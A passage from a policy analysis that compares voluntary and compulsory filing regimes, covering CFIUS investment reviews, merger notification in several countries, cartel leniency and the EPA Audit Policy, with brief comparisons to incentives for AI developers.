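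The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, a California maker of equipment for large control-room video displays, in February 2020. In July 2025 Trump ordered Suirui to sell it within 120 days, out of concern that someone could compromise Jupiter's products in military and critical-infrastructure settings. Suirui had by then owned the business for more than five years, well beyond the usual three-year limit. The case showed other buyers that the government can force a sale years after a purchase, even an obscure one.

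All four buyers had Chinese owners, so the cases are better evidence of the danger to Chinese investors than to a Canadian pension fund. The cases are also a selected group, because a non-notified deal becomes well known only when something goes wrong.

### Who files

The table gives yearly figures from CFIUS. If the parties to a deal withdraw their notice and file again, the deal counts more than once. Before 2020, only certain deals qualified for a declaration.

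| Year | Declarations | Cleared on the declaration | Notices | Notices investigated | Notices withdrawn | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 2 | 229 | 158 | 66 | 1 |
| 2019 | 94 | 35 | 231 | 113 | 30 | 1 |
| 2020 | 126 | 81 | 187 | 88 | 29 | 1 |
| 2021 | 164 | 120 | 272 | 130 | 74 | 0 |
| 2022 | 154 | 90 | 286 | 163 | 88 | 0 |
| 2023 | 109 | 83 | 233 | 128 | 57 | 0 |
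| 2024 | 116 | 91 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 2 |
| 2025 | 140 | 92 | 207 | 114 | 61 | 2 |

Presidential decisions are rare. There were nine from 2016 to 2025, compared with 2,263 notices. That count understates the government's power over deals, because parties who expect a refusal usually abandon the deal first. Conditions are more common. CFIUS cleared 15 of the 2025 notices with mitigation agreements, and at the end of that year it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions.

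Declarations became a less reliable way to get quick clearance in 2025. CFIUS cleared 66% of them, down from 78% in 2024, a decline that *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) also notes. In 36 cases, twice as often as the year before, CFIUS asked for a full notice after the parties had already spent a month on the declaration.

Investors seem to choose between a declaration and a notice according to how difficult they expect the review to be. From 2023 to 2025, Japanese investors filed 45 declarations and 62 notices, while Chinese investors (including those from Hong Kong) filed nine declarations and 92 notices. A Chinese buyer has little reason to file a 30-day declaration if CFIUS will probably respond by requesting a notice. However, refiling inflates the Chinese count. When each deal is counted once, investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates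 and Canada filed the most notices in 2025.

Only a small minority of investors file. Heifetz and Grotto estimate that more than 10,000 deals a year fall within CFIUS's jurisdiction, of which the Committee has recently reviewed 300 to 500. In 2025 officials identified thousands of possible non-notified transactions, looked into 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings. In two other cases the parties filed after officials contacted them but before a formal request. Formal inquiries had risen in 2024, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the long government shutdown probably explains their fall in 2025.

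These figures allow a rough estimate of p0. Nine requests against nearly 10,000 unfiled deals is a rate of about one in a thousand. Suppose an investor buys a company for $100 million and would lose $30 million in a forced sale (both invented figures). Even if every request for a filing led to a forced sale, the average investor's expected loss would be about $30,000. The fee for a notice alone is $75,000, so filing one isn't worthwhile. An investor that puts its own chance of a forced sale at 10% has an expected loss of $3 million, and should file if it has a realistic chance of clearance. Because p0 varies among investors, a small minority can have good reasons to file even though thousands of others have good reasons not to.

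The buyer and the seller may also disagree about filing. Floyd argues that an American company selling all its assets has little reason to file, because review might stop the sale and any later order to divest would fall on the buyer. He proposes making such sellers hand back their earnings if the deal turns out to threaten national security. A well-advised buyer already has some protection, since it can refuse to close without clearance or offer a lower price. Floyd's concern is strongest when the buyer doesn't know the rules or is willing to take the risk.

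Outsiders can't check much of this. The law keeps filings confidential, including the fact that one exists, so a researcher looking at an acquisition usually can't tell whether the parties filed. Some listed companies disclose their filings, but those companies are a poor guide to private startups. No one knows how many unfiled deals would have worried the Committee. It learned of the nine it asked about in 2025 through tips, press reports, databases and intelligence. No count would include a harmful deal that left no such trace, or a deal that the parties dropped or kept small to avoid review.

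### Why Congress made some filings compulsory

Voluntary filing works badly when a buyer expects a refusal and thinks nobody will notice the deal. Before 2018, some purchases of small stakes in technology startups fit this description. These purchases rarely made the news, and they usually fell outside CFIUS's jurisdiction if they didn't give the buyer control, but they could still let a company owned by a foreign government see valuable research. Lawmakers were especially worried about Chinese investment.

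The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* extended the Committee's jurisdiction to these smaller stakes and made some filings compulsory. Parties must file when a foreign government has a substantial interest in an investor that is acquiring a substantial interest in a sensitive US business. The Act also let the Committee require filings for deals involving critical technologies, which it began to do in November 2018. The Committee first used industry codes to help decide which deals qualified, but later switched to whether the company would need a US export authorization to share its technology with the buyer. Parties who must file can choose a declaration or a notice, and they risk a fine if they don't file.

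The act also gave investors who could still choose more reason to file. It required the Committee to set up a process for finding non-notified transactions, which raised p0, and it created the declaration, which made filing cheaper. Filings rose from 249 in 2018 to 440 in 2022, but the act changed so much at once that we can't tell from the increase how much either measure contributed.

Mandatory filing created its own problems. Heifetz and Grotto found that CFIUS lawyers agree the definition of critical technology covers ordinary encryption, so thousands of companies have to work out whether everyday software triggers a filing. They also report that investors commonly keep their stakes below 10%, a relevant threshold for jurisdiction. Even mandatory filing depends partly on honesty. In 2025 the Committee formally found two failures to make a required filing, and it continued to receive reports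 from parties who thought they had missed one.

### A faster route for repeat filers

Some investors file repeatedly and answer many of the same questions each time. In May 2025 the Treasury announced a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, now called the Known Investor Program. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), officials tested it on a selected group in the second half of 2025 and described it as an abridged review for repeat filers. The program was not yet open in September 2026, but a Treasury official said then that it should start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

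Under the CFIUS Known Investor Program, an investor gives CFIUS information about its business, technology and governance before it has a deal to file. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) says this would give officials a head start on any later case. The criteria that the Treasury proposed in February 2026 concern the investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or "Adversary Countries", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). They don't formally limit the program to certain countries.

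The law firm Pillsbury stresses that membership in the program doesn't guarantee approval and that officials will still judge each deal separately. A known investor completes a long questionnaire at the start and can hope for a lower D and K on every filing in return. If the questionnaire cost $200,000 to complete and saved $50,000 per deal (invented figures again), the investor would break even on its fourth deal, but a company that buys one American business in a decade would not recover the expense.

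### Attractions and complaints

Besides the safe harbor, filers get a timetable. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 67% of deals within the 30-day assessment of a declaration or the first 45 days of a notice, not counting days when a lack of funding paused the deadlines. Filers also deal with one committee instead of approaching nine agencies separately. The process is confidential, so a buyer can explore conditions or abandon the deal without the Committee announcing that it had doubts.

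An objection from CFIUS can also do the buyer more harm after closing than before. Before closing, the buyer loses its legal fees and perhaps a payment it had promised the seller. Three years later, it may have merged the two companies' staff, products and data, and bidders for the business will know that it has to sell. Filing therefore has some value even to an investor that fears a refusal, if it expects the Committee to find the deal eventually.

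Investors complain most readily about delay. The legal deadlines are suspended when government funding lapses. For cases filed in 2025, the lapses continued into the following spring and stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total. CFIUS excludes those days from its published averages, so its median of 91 days for a notice that goes to investigation understates how long some parties waited. Withdrawing and refiling a notice can add months more. Heifetz and Grotto argue that the largest cost comes earlier, when thousands of parties each year pay lawyers just to decide whether to file. Those lawyers have few precedents to work from because CFIUS publishes almost nothing about past cases.

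Politics is harder to plan for. The news service MLex, in *CFIUS politicization, state CFIUS copycats foreshadow 2026*, wrote that 2025 had brought "an end to any illusions" about the review. The best-known example is Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. The companies submitted the deal for review, and Japan is a close ally, but the deal became an issue in the 2024 presidential election and President Joe Biden blocked it in January 2025. Trump ordered a new review and let the purchase go ahead that June, after the companies signed a mitigation agreement giving the government a veto over some major decisions at U.S. Steel. The safe harbor could not help Nippon Steel before then because it applies only after a deal is cleared.

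## What happens when merger notification is voluntary?

CFIUS combines voluntary filing with a safe harbor, so its record can't show how many investors would file without the safe harbor. Merger control, in which a competition authority checks whether a deal will leave customers with too little choice, offers more variety. Many countries ban mergers that substantially lessen competition, but they differ on whether firms must notify the authority, what a firm risks by not doing so, and whether the authority can still sue a firm whose deal has passed review.

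### American mergers before and after 1976

The Clayton Act of 1914 banned anticompetitive acquisitions but did not require firms to announce them. Rivals could merge quietly and hope their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time officials found out. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* says that these "midnight mergers" went on for decades. Even a firm that expected to lose in court had a reason to complete its merger first. El Paso Natural Gas bought a rival pipeline company in 1957, and the government sued that year. The Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give the company up in 1964, but the separation was not complete until 1974. In the participation condition, such delays kept L, the cost of intervention, low for a firm that stayed silent.

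The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made notice mandatory for deals above a size threshold. The parties must file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days before closing. This gives either agency time to demand documents and ask a court to stop the deal. A firm that closes without a required filing risks a fine of more than $50,000 a day.

The old arrangement still applies to deals below the threshold. Firms don't have to report them, but the agencies can still sue. A 2001 change in the law moved many deals into this group by raising the minimum threshold from $15 million to $50 million, as *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* describes. Filings fell from 4,926 in the 2000 fiscal year to 1,187 in 2002, although a slump in dealmaking explains part of the drop.

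Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) uses this change to study what firms do when they no longer have to report mergers. It compares newly exempt deals with other deals before and after 2001, a method called difference-in-differences, so that a general boom or slump doesn't distort the result. Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to firms responding to the lighter scrutiny.

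Anticompetitive mergers remained illegal after the amendment, and the agencies could still sue over a $40 million deal. The only change was that firms no longer had to notify them of it. Even so, for those firms, p0, the chance of intervention without review, fell close to zero.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected to the study on the grounds that more mergers between competitors need not mean worse markets, since some mergers cut costs. Later research on American dialysis clinics weakens this objection. According to Microeconomic Insights, exempt mergers in that industry almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse, while the authorities policed reported mergers effectively and cheaply. Requiring every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 to be reported would have brought about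 $2 billion in benefits and cost $10 million. The harm is probably greater in dialysis than in most industries, because patients need treatment several times a week and can't easily travel far for it.

Evidence from share prices covers many industries but is weaker. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* found that buyers in below-threshold mergers earned higher abnormal returns (share-price gains beyond what the market would predict) than buyers in other mergers. So did the buyers' competitors. If a merger only made the buyer more efficient, its competitors should suffer, so their gains suggest that investors expected higher prices across the industry. Investors might also have seen the deal as a good sign for the industry.

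The FTC now adjusts the merger notification threshold every year, and in 2025 it was $126.4 million. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) notes that the vast majority of American deals don't undergo antitrust review.

### What silence risks in other countries

In Britain, firms choose whether to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a merger, but the CMA also looks for deals that nobody submitted and can investigate them. It can order the buyer to keep the two businesses separate during the investigation, which removes much of the advantage of closing the deal before a review.

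Completing a merger without notifying the regulator can be expensive. In May 2020, Meta bought Giphy, a library of short animated images, for a reported $400 million without notifying the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA ordered Meta to keep Giphy separate, fined Meta £50.5 million for breaching that order, and finally required it to sell Giphy. Shutterstock bought Giphy in 2023 for $53 million.

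A British buyer's risk doesn't last long, though. The CMA generally has four months to open an in-depth investigation, starting when the deal closes or when its main facts become public, whichever is later. A buyer can therefore announce the deal, close it and wait. If the deal stays secret, the four months never start, so firms have a reason to be open even if they don't file.

In New Zealand, a firm may apply to the Commerce Commission for clearance. If the Commission grants it and the deal closes within a year, nobody can challenge the deal under the merger law. The Commission must be satisfied that the merger is unlikely to lessen competition substantially, so an unresolved doubt counts against the applicant. If the firm doesn't apply, the Commission has to prove the harm in court, so a firm with a borderline deal gives up an advantage by applying.

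Until 2026, Australian firms could choose between a merger review with immunity and one without. After an informal review, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) might say that it did not intend to sue, based on what it knew at the time. A formal process called "authorisation" protected the deal from court action. According to the Australian Treasury's *Merger Reform* (2024), 99% of the mergers notified in 2022–23 went through informal review. Firms had applied for authorisation only seven times since November 2017.

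Price explains some of this. The Treasury estimated the direct cost of a simple deal that ends after the first phase at about A$288,000 for an informal public review and A$869,000 for an authorisation. Most informal reviews were also confidential and took little more than three weeks. Firms evidently thought immunity wasn't worth the extra money, time and publicity. They may have been right, since a firm that already has the regulator's informal assurance has much less to fear from a lawsuit, so immunity adds less protection.

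| Regime | Must firms notify? | What a silent firm risks | Can the authority act after a favorable review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US before 1976 | No | A lawsuit, often years after closing | Yes |
| US now, above the threshold | Yes | Daily fines and a lawsuit | Yes |
| US now, below the threshold | No | A lawsuit, if officials hear of the deal | Yes |
| UK merger control | No | Call-in, an order to hold the businesses separate, a forced sale | Ordinarily no |
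| New Zealand | No | A lawsuit, penalties, a forced sale | Ordinarily no |
| Australia before 2026, informal review | No | A lawsuit, penalties, a forced sale | Yes |
| Australia before 2026, authorisation | No | A lawsuit, penalties, a forced sale | Ordinarily no |
| Australia now, above the thresholds | Yes | Penalties and a void deal | Ordinarily no |

### Which firms come forward

Australia's old system also prompted the most detailed attempt to predict who volunteers. *Compulsory or Voluntary Pre-merger Notification* (Choe and Shekhar, 2009) models mergers that can be worth a lot or a little to the parties, and can be good or bad for the public. The parties know which kind of merger they have, but the regulator doesn't. If they notify, the regulator learns which kind it is and may negotiate changes. If they don't, the regulator investigates with some probability, but only after the deal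 has closed, when it's too late to negotiate.

Firms with a harmless merger don't notify, because an investigation would clear them anyway and notifying costs money. Firms with a harmful but very profitable merger don't notify either, since they would fight in court whether or not they had notified. Firms whose merger is harmful but only modestly profitable aren't willing to fight, so they may prefer to notify and settle.

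Let b be what such a merger is worth to the parties, α the share of it that they would lose in a settlement, n the cost of notifying, and f the penalty if the regulator catches them. Notifying leaves them with b(1 − α) − n. If the chance of investigation is σ, silence is worth (1 − σ)b − σf on average. Notifying is better when

σ > (αb + n) / (b + f)

In the paper's numerical example, the merger is worth $2 million, a settlement costs $1 million, notifying costs $600,000 and the penalty is $6 million. The firm notifies if the chance of investigation is above 20%. Doubling the penalty would lower that threshold to about 11%.

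Voluntary notification works only if the regulator keeps investigating mergers that firms don't notify. If it never did, no firm would notify. But investigations cost money, and they are less worthwhile when most of the firms that would settle have already notified. In the example's equilibrium, the regulator investigates 20% of the mergers that weren't notified, and 99.6% of firms with harmful, modestly profitable mergers notify.

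Choe and Shekhar conclude that voluntary notification can achieve much the same results as compulsory notification at lower cost. In their example, it saves $617,000 per merger, $576,000 of which comes from firms making fewer notifications. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumed $600,000 cost of notifying, which includes delay and leaked information as well as paperwork. The Treasury later estimated that preparing a simple informal notification cost A$38,000.

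The evidence comes from 850 mergers that the ACCC considered between January 1996 and June 2002. The parties had notified 547 of them, and the ACCC had heard about the remaining 303 in other ways.

| How the ACCC learned of the merger | Mergers | ACCC objected | Parties renegotiated | Parties withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the parties | 547 | 48 (8.8%) | 35 | 13 |
| From someone else | 303 | 8 (2.6%) | 2 | 6 |

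As the model predicts, notified mergers drew more objections and settlements. But the ACCC did not object to 499 of the 547 notified mergers, or 91%, and in the model firms with harmless mergers don't notify. Choe and Shekhar suggest that these firms notified as a precaution because the ACCC's guidelines were unclear. Notifying also added little delay, as notified mergers took an average of 72 days to complete and the others took 66.

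They also looked at share prices. Over the three days around the announcement, firms that notified had abnormal returns of 4.8% and firms that didn't had 5.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Among mergers that drew no objection, firms that didn't notify had higher abnormal returns over five days (7.9% against 4.1%), but the gap was significant in only one of two statistical tests, and only at the weak 10% level.

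A more serious weakness is that the sample comes from the ACCC's own register, so even its "unnotified" deals are ones that somebody reported or the ACCC found. It can't include harmful mergers that the ACCC never noticed, which are the main danger of a voluntary system.

Still, hundreds of firms notified the ACCC of their mergers even though the law didn't require it and the ACCC's answer gave them no immunity. The ACCC had a reputation for seeking heavy penalties from firms that merged without notifying it. A safe harbor is therefore not essential to participation, at least where review is quick and firms take the threat of penalties seriously.

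Gonzalez and Benitez, in *Optimal pre-merger notification mechanisms*, compared the two systems in theory and also found advantages in voluntary notice. The regulator can learn about a deal from whether the firm files, and can use everything it knows, not just the deal's size, to decide what to investigate. They add that the prospect of negotiated remedies encourages firms to notify. But if the law caps the fine for failing to notify, they recommend voluntary notice for small deals and compulsory notice for large ones. A capped fine that worries a small firm may still be trivial compared with the profit from a large merger.

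### Why Australia made notice compulsory

By 2024 the Australian Treasury had concluded that which mergers the ACCC saw depended on firms' appetite for risk. New data on workers moving between employers suggested that Australia had about 1,500 mergers a year, while the ACCC was considering around 330.

Even those figures overstated how many firms volunteered. Of the 366 mergers the ACCC considered in 2022–23, it learned of 186, about half, only because the Foreign Investment Review Board, which screens foreign buyers, referred them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explained that the Board would not approve a purchase until the ACCC confirmed that it had no competition concerns. Firms approached the ACCC themselves about at most 180 mergers, roughly 12% of a typical year's total.

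The worst gap the Treasury described involved Petstock, Australia's second-largest chain of specialist pet shops. Petstock made many acquisitions between 2017 and 2022 without directly notifying the ACCC, which found out only when the supermarket group Woolworths proposed to buy 55% of Petstock. The ACCC had significant concerns about four of the earlier purchases, covering more than 50 shops, and in December 2023 it accepted Petstock's offer to sell assets. The Treasury calculated that an undetected merger of this type could cost customers between A$370 million and A$1.8 billion. It reached that range by applying a price rise of 5% or 10% to a whole A$3.7 billion market for two to five years, so the range illustrates possible harm and is not an estimate of the harm Petstock caused.

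Firms that did notify the ACCC could be uncooperative, since they chose what to tell it and could complete a deal, or threaten to, before it finished its review. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said firms often prioritized filings in countries where notification was compulsory, according to A&O Shearman's *Australia's ACCC proposes major shift to mandatory merger regime*. A voluntary review can therefore receive less attention than mandatory ones, even from firms that intend to take part.

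The Treasury considered keeping notification voluntary and adding formal immunity for mergers that the ACCC cleared, much as New Zealand does. It rejected the idea because it wasn't clear that immunity would lead firms to notify the ACCC of deals they would otherwise not report, and firms would still have little reason to cooperate. Immunity appeals most to a firm that expects clearance. Petstock's problem purchases might not have passed review, so immunity would have given it little reason to file.

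The evidence for compulsory notification was also incomplete. The Treasury admitted that it couldn't measure how many unnotified mergers were harmful, and relied on six examples from eight years, some involving several deals. Chambers' *Submission on Australia's merger rules and processes* argued that a change should rest on clear evidence that the ACCC was missing unlawful deals. Notification also doesn't guarantee a good decision. The ACCC examined the fuel company Caltex's 2017 purchase of the Milemaker petrol stations and allowed it, but later found that the purchase had raised nearby prices by about 0.8 cents a liter, costing drivers around A$6 million a year.

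Notification became compulsory on 1 January 2026 for deals above set thresholds. Parties must wait for a decision before closing, and a deal is void if they skip a required notification. MinterEllison's *Six months in* (2026) reports that proposed legislation would change the automatic voiding. Firms can apply for a waiver from full notification for low-risk deals.

| Period | Notifications | Waiver applications |
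|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 (voluntary) | 13 | Not yet available |
| January to March 2026 | 50 | 108 |
| April to June 2026 | 95 | 178 |

These figures come from Gilbert + Tobin's *New merger regime first quarter insights* (2026) and the firm's update for the following quarter. The jump after December exaggerates the effect of making notification compulsory, because firms could still use the old informal review during the voluntary months. A better comparison is between the 431 notifications and waiver applications the ACCC received in six months of compulsory notice and the old yearly average of 330.

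Few of the deals have needed a detailed review. By 30 June the ACCC had approved 115 in the first phase and sent six to the second, and it had made 92% of its decisions within 20 business days, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC publishes FY25/26 data on the new merger control regime* (2026). Many waiver applications in the second quarter concerned local purchases of pubs, restaurants, vets and car dealers, so these buyers had to prepare applications for deals that were unlikely to raise concerns. But the ACCC told Maguire and Sinha (2026), in *ACCC reports sharp uptick in Australian merger filings after regime change*, that it now sees deals earlier and is among the first authorities consulted on global ones. Compulsory notification therefore seems to have fixed the problem of priority quickly. It will take much longer to find out whether it has stopped harmful mergers that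 the old system would have missed.

### Passing review without immunity

American firms must notify the government of mergers above a set threshold, but notifying doesn't protect them from a later challenge. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, an agency's failure to act "shall not bar any proceeding or any action" over the same deal later.

The FTC can challenge a merger years after reviewing it. It investigated Meta's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and closed the case without action, then let Meta buy WhatsApp in 2014. In December 2020 the FTC sued Meta, arguing that it had bought both companies to protect a monopoly, and asked the court to break it up. Judge James Boasberg let the case go to trial despite the earlier reviews.

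Meta won in November 2025 because Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and it hadn't, since Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC's earlier reviews of the purchases didn't decide the case. When the FTC appealed in January 2026, Meta had spent five years defending purchases that the same agency had reviewed and not challenged. The long delay between the purchases and the suit had also helped Meta, because the market had changed in the meantime. A group of states that brought a similar suit lost because they had waited too long, but courts don't generally reject federal government suits for that reason.

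In August 2021, facing a surge of filings, the FTC began sending form letters to companies whose deals it couldn't fully investigate before the waiting period ended. It warned them that the investigation remained open and that they would close their deals at their own risk. The letters gave the FTC no new power, but companies that received one could no longer treat the end of the waiting period as a fairly reassuring sign. The FTC had told them explicitly that it hadn't reached an answer, much like the "shrug" that CFIUS gives some investors.

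Private parties can also sue to undo a merger. The Justice Department reviewed the door maker Jeld-Wen's purchase of a competitor in 2012 and took no action. Four years later a customer, Steves and Sons, sued and persuaded a court to order the sale of a factory, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2021. A regulator's promise not to sue would not have protected Jeld-Wen from this suit unless it had also bound private parties.

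Firms put up with this partly because they can't opt out of review when planning a large American merger, so the thousands of filings made each year are weak evidence of how many firms would volunteer on the same terms. Later challenges to reviewed deals are also rare, which keeps p1, the chance of intervention after review, low even though the law sets no limit on it. And the buyer starts earning from the merger as soon as it closes. If a challenge comes eight years later, the buyer will have had eight years of profits, and a judge may hesitate to separate businesses that merged so long ago.

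Some firms file voluntarily to get certainty. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) explains that in Mexico, before a recent reform, companies did this when they weren't sure whether a deal met the compulsory thresholds and wanted to rule out a later investigation.

### Britain's mixed system for security reviews

The UK's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, makes notification mandatory for some deals and voluntary for others, depending mainly on sector instead of size. Buyers must notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company working in any of 17 sensitive areas, including defense, energy and artificial intelligence. A deal that closes without the required approval is void, and the buyer risks fines and prison.

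Notification is voluntary outside the listed sectors, but it can protect a buyer from having the deal called in later. The government can call in an unnotified deal for up to five years after closing, but only within six months of learning about it. A firm that notifies usually gets an answer within 30 working days. If the government decides not to call the deal in, it can't reverse that decision unless someone gave it false or misleading information.

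Few buyers file when notification is voluntary. In the year to March 2025, the government received 1,143 notifications, of which 954 were compulsory and 132 voluntary. Two years earlier, it received 671 compulsory and 180 voluntary ones. The totals don't show why voluntary filings fell. Advisers may have learned which deals the government ignores, which would save harmless buyers an expense, or buyers may have come to think that nobody would check.

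The remaining 57 notifications in the year to March 2025 came from parties asking the government to validate deals that had closed without a required approval. There were 15 such requests two years earlier. Some of these buyers probably hadn't realized that the company they bought fell within one of the 17 areas, whose legal definitions are long and technical.

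## How much participation does a safe harbor buy?

Most Australian firms went without merger immunity because getting it took more time and money than an informal review and brought more publicity. American agencies have offered safe harbors on many other terms, with very mixed results. Those results suggest that a safe harbor works best on firms that already fear prosecution or lawsuits, and that it can't make a program succeed if firms don't find the program useful.

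The term covers promises that differ in what they protect and in who has to keep them.

| What the firm is promised | Who has to honor it | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, or a smaller one, for what it discloses | The agency or prosecutor that made the promise | Late or incomplete disclosure, failure to fix the problem, repeat offenses |
| Limited liability to people it harms | Courts, because a statute tells them to | Fraud, willful misconduct, changes to an approved product |
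| A presumption that it followed a rule | The regulator or court that applies the rule | Evidence that the firm broke the rule |

An agency can waive its own penalties, but only a law can stop an injured customer from suing. A presumption of compliance puts the burden of proof on the other side, so a firm can still lose if that side has good evidence.

A waived penalty may be worth little to a company that mainly fears lawsuits. Suppose a company finds a fault that could bring a $10m fine and $40m in damages (invented figures). If it stays silent, it faces a 20% chance of the fine and a 10% chance of paying the damages, for an expected cost of $6m. If it reports the fault, the agency waives the fine, but the report gives victims evidence and raises their chance of winning to 50%. That raises the expected cost to $20m, so the company stays silent. If a statute also capped damages at $10m for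 companies that report, the expected cost of reporting would fall to $5m and the company would report the fault.

### Cartel leniency

Companies in a cartel secretly agree on prices instead of competing. In 1978 the US Justice Department began offering leniency to cartel members that confessed, but prosecutors decided case by case whether to grant it. About one company a year applied.

In August 1993 the US Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first qualifying company to confess to an antitrust crime before an investigation began. It also protected employees who cooperated, and it let a company qualify after an investigation had started if prosecutors still lacked the evidence to convict it. Applications rose to more than one a month, and officials later put the rate at about two a month.

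Leniency binds only the Justice Department. Foreign authorities can still fine the company, and its customers can still sue. To qualify, the company must leave the cartel, cooperate fully and repay victims where possible, and it must not have forced others to join. The department withdrew leniency from the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen in 2004, accusing it of staying in a cartel after discovering it, and later brought charges. A federal judge dismissed the charges in 2007 because the company had kept its side of the agreement. A cartel member can therefore ask a court to enforce a leniency agreement, but a developer has no such option under Executive Order 14409.

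The 1993 policy changed both sides of the participation condition. It cut p1, the chance of intervention after coming forward, almost to zero for the first company to confess. It also raised p0, the chance of intervention after staying silent, because another cartel member might confess first. An AI developer doesn't face that risk, because a rival can't hand over a model it doesn't have. A similar promise would therefore probably draw fewer developers than cartel members.

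More confessions don't prove that leniency reduces price-fixing, because nobody can count undetected cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, addressed this problem with a model of how cartels form and end. If leniency helps authorities detect cartels, discoveries should jump as soon as it begins. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level because fewer cartels exist. Miller found this pattern in all the federal cartel cases from a 20-year period, taken together. The estimates implied that detection rose by about 60% and that the rate of cartel formation fell by about as much.

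Other changes could explain part of this. Congress raised the maximum corporate fine from $1 million to $10 million in 1990, and new sentencing guidelines allowed much larger penalties. In 1999 the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay $500 million for its part in a vitamin cartel. Fines on that scale would give companies a reason to confess under almost any leniency policy.

The European Commission's first leniency program, adopted in 1996, left companies less certain of full immunity than the American program did. *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (Brenner, 2009) found no evidence that it made collusion harder. The Commission made immunity more predictable in 2002, but most of Brenner's data, which ran from 1990 to 2003, came from before that change. The finding fits the view that certainty attracts confessions, but companies also had less to fear from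 the Commission, which couldn't send executives to prison as American courts could.

A 2004 American law that gave leniency recipients some protection from private lawsuits seems to have brought in more valuable confessions, but not many more in total. Victims of a cartel can normally claim three times their losses, and each member can be liable for the harm done by all of them. Under the law, a leniency recipient that helps the victims pays only for the actual losses caused by its own sales. *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (Government Accountability Office, 2011) found little change in the total number of applications afterwards. But successful applications that exposed wrongdoing the Justice Department didn't already know about nearly doubled from the six years before the law to the six years after. Defense lawyers told the office that prison and corporate fines were still the strongest reasons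 to apply.

Leniency applications have since fallen in much of the world, dropping by more than half between 2015 and 2021 according to OECD figures. Many lawyers blame the growing cost of damages suits and of confessing to several authorities at once. Applications would also fall if deterrence worked, since there would be fewer cartels to report. The American trend is harder to follow because the Justice Department doesn't regularly publish its count. In 2022 the department tightened its terms, requiring companies to report promptly after discovering a violation and to improve their compliance programs.

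### The EPA's Audit Policy

The Environmental Protection Agency has offered a more limited discount on its fines since 1995. One part of a fine recovers what a firm saved or gained by breaking the law, and the other, the "gravity" part, punishes the violation. Under the Audit Policy, the agency drops the gravity part if a firm finds a violation through systematic self-auditing, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent another. If the firm found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the agency drops 75% of the gravity part.

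Under the EPA's policy, a firm that gets a discount on its fine still owes the part that recovers its gains from the violation. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify for the discount. The policy is only a guideline for EPA staff, so it gives firms no enforceable right to the discount, and it doesn't bind anyone who sues over the pollution.

The EPA presented participation as a success, announcing that about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared what firms disclosed in 137 Audit Policy cases, covering about 3,400 violations, with the EPA's ordinary enforcement cases from the same years.

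| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including illegal emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine before any Audit Policy discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency proceedings, $527,236 in court |

One EPA newsletter highlighted 600 disclosed violations. The telephone company GTE committed 511 of them by failing to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. Firefighters may need such notices, but the low fines suggest that most of the disclosed violations were minor.

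Pfaff and Sanchirico offered an explanation based on the structure of the discount. Let F be the total fine, x the share of it that is punishment, and p the chance that the EPA finds the violation by itself. A firm that reports pays F(1 − x), and one that stays silent pays pF on average. Reporting is cheaper when

x > 1 − p

Whether reporting makes sense depends on the chance of detection and the share of the fine that is punishment, not on the fine's total size. Punishment made up 98% of GTE's potential fine ($2.38 million, against $52,264 in savings), so reporting made sense if the chance of detection was above roughly 2%. If a factory has avoided buying expensive pollution equipment, and half its fine would recover those savings, reporting makes sense only if the chance of detection is above 50%. The policy therefore gives the firms that profited most from breaking the law the least reason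 to report.

Private lawsuits may have the same effect. A firm that corrects a missed report generally can't be sued over it, whereas a firm that admits to an illegal discharge may give its neighbors grounds to sue. Pfaff and Sanchirico also considered whether firms disclose trivial violations to win goodwill or draw attention away from serious ones. They couldn't separate these explanations with their data, or tell how many firms had audited themselves and fixed what they found without disclosing it, which would also be good for the environment.

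Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if they had recently faced any of several enforcement measures. *Should you turn yourself in?*, which used data on hazardous waste, similarly found more disclosure among facilities that inspectors visited often. Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported.

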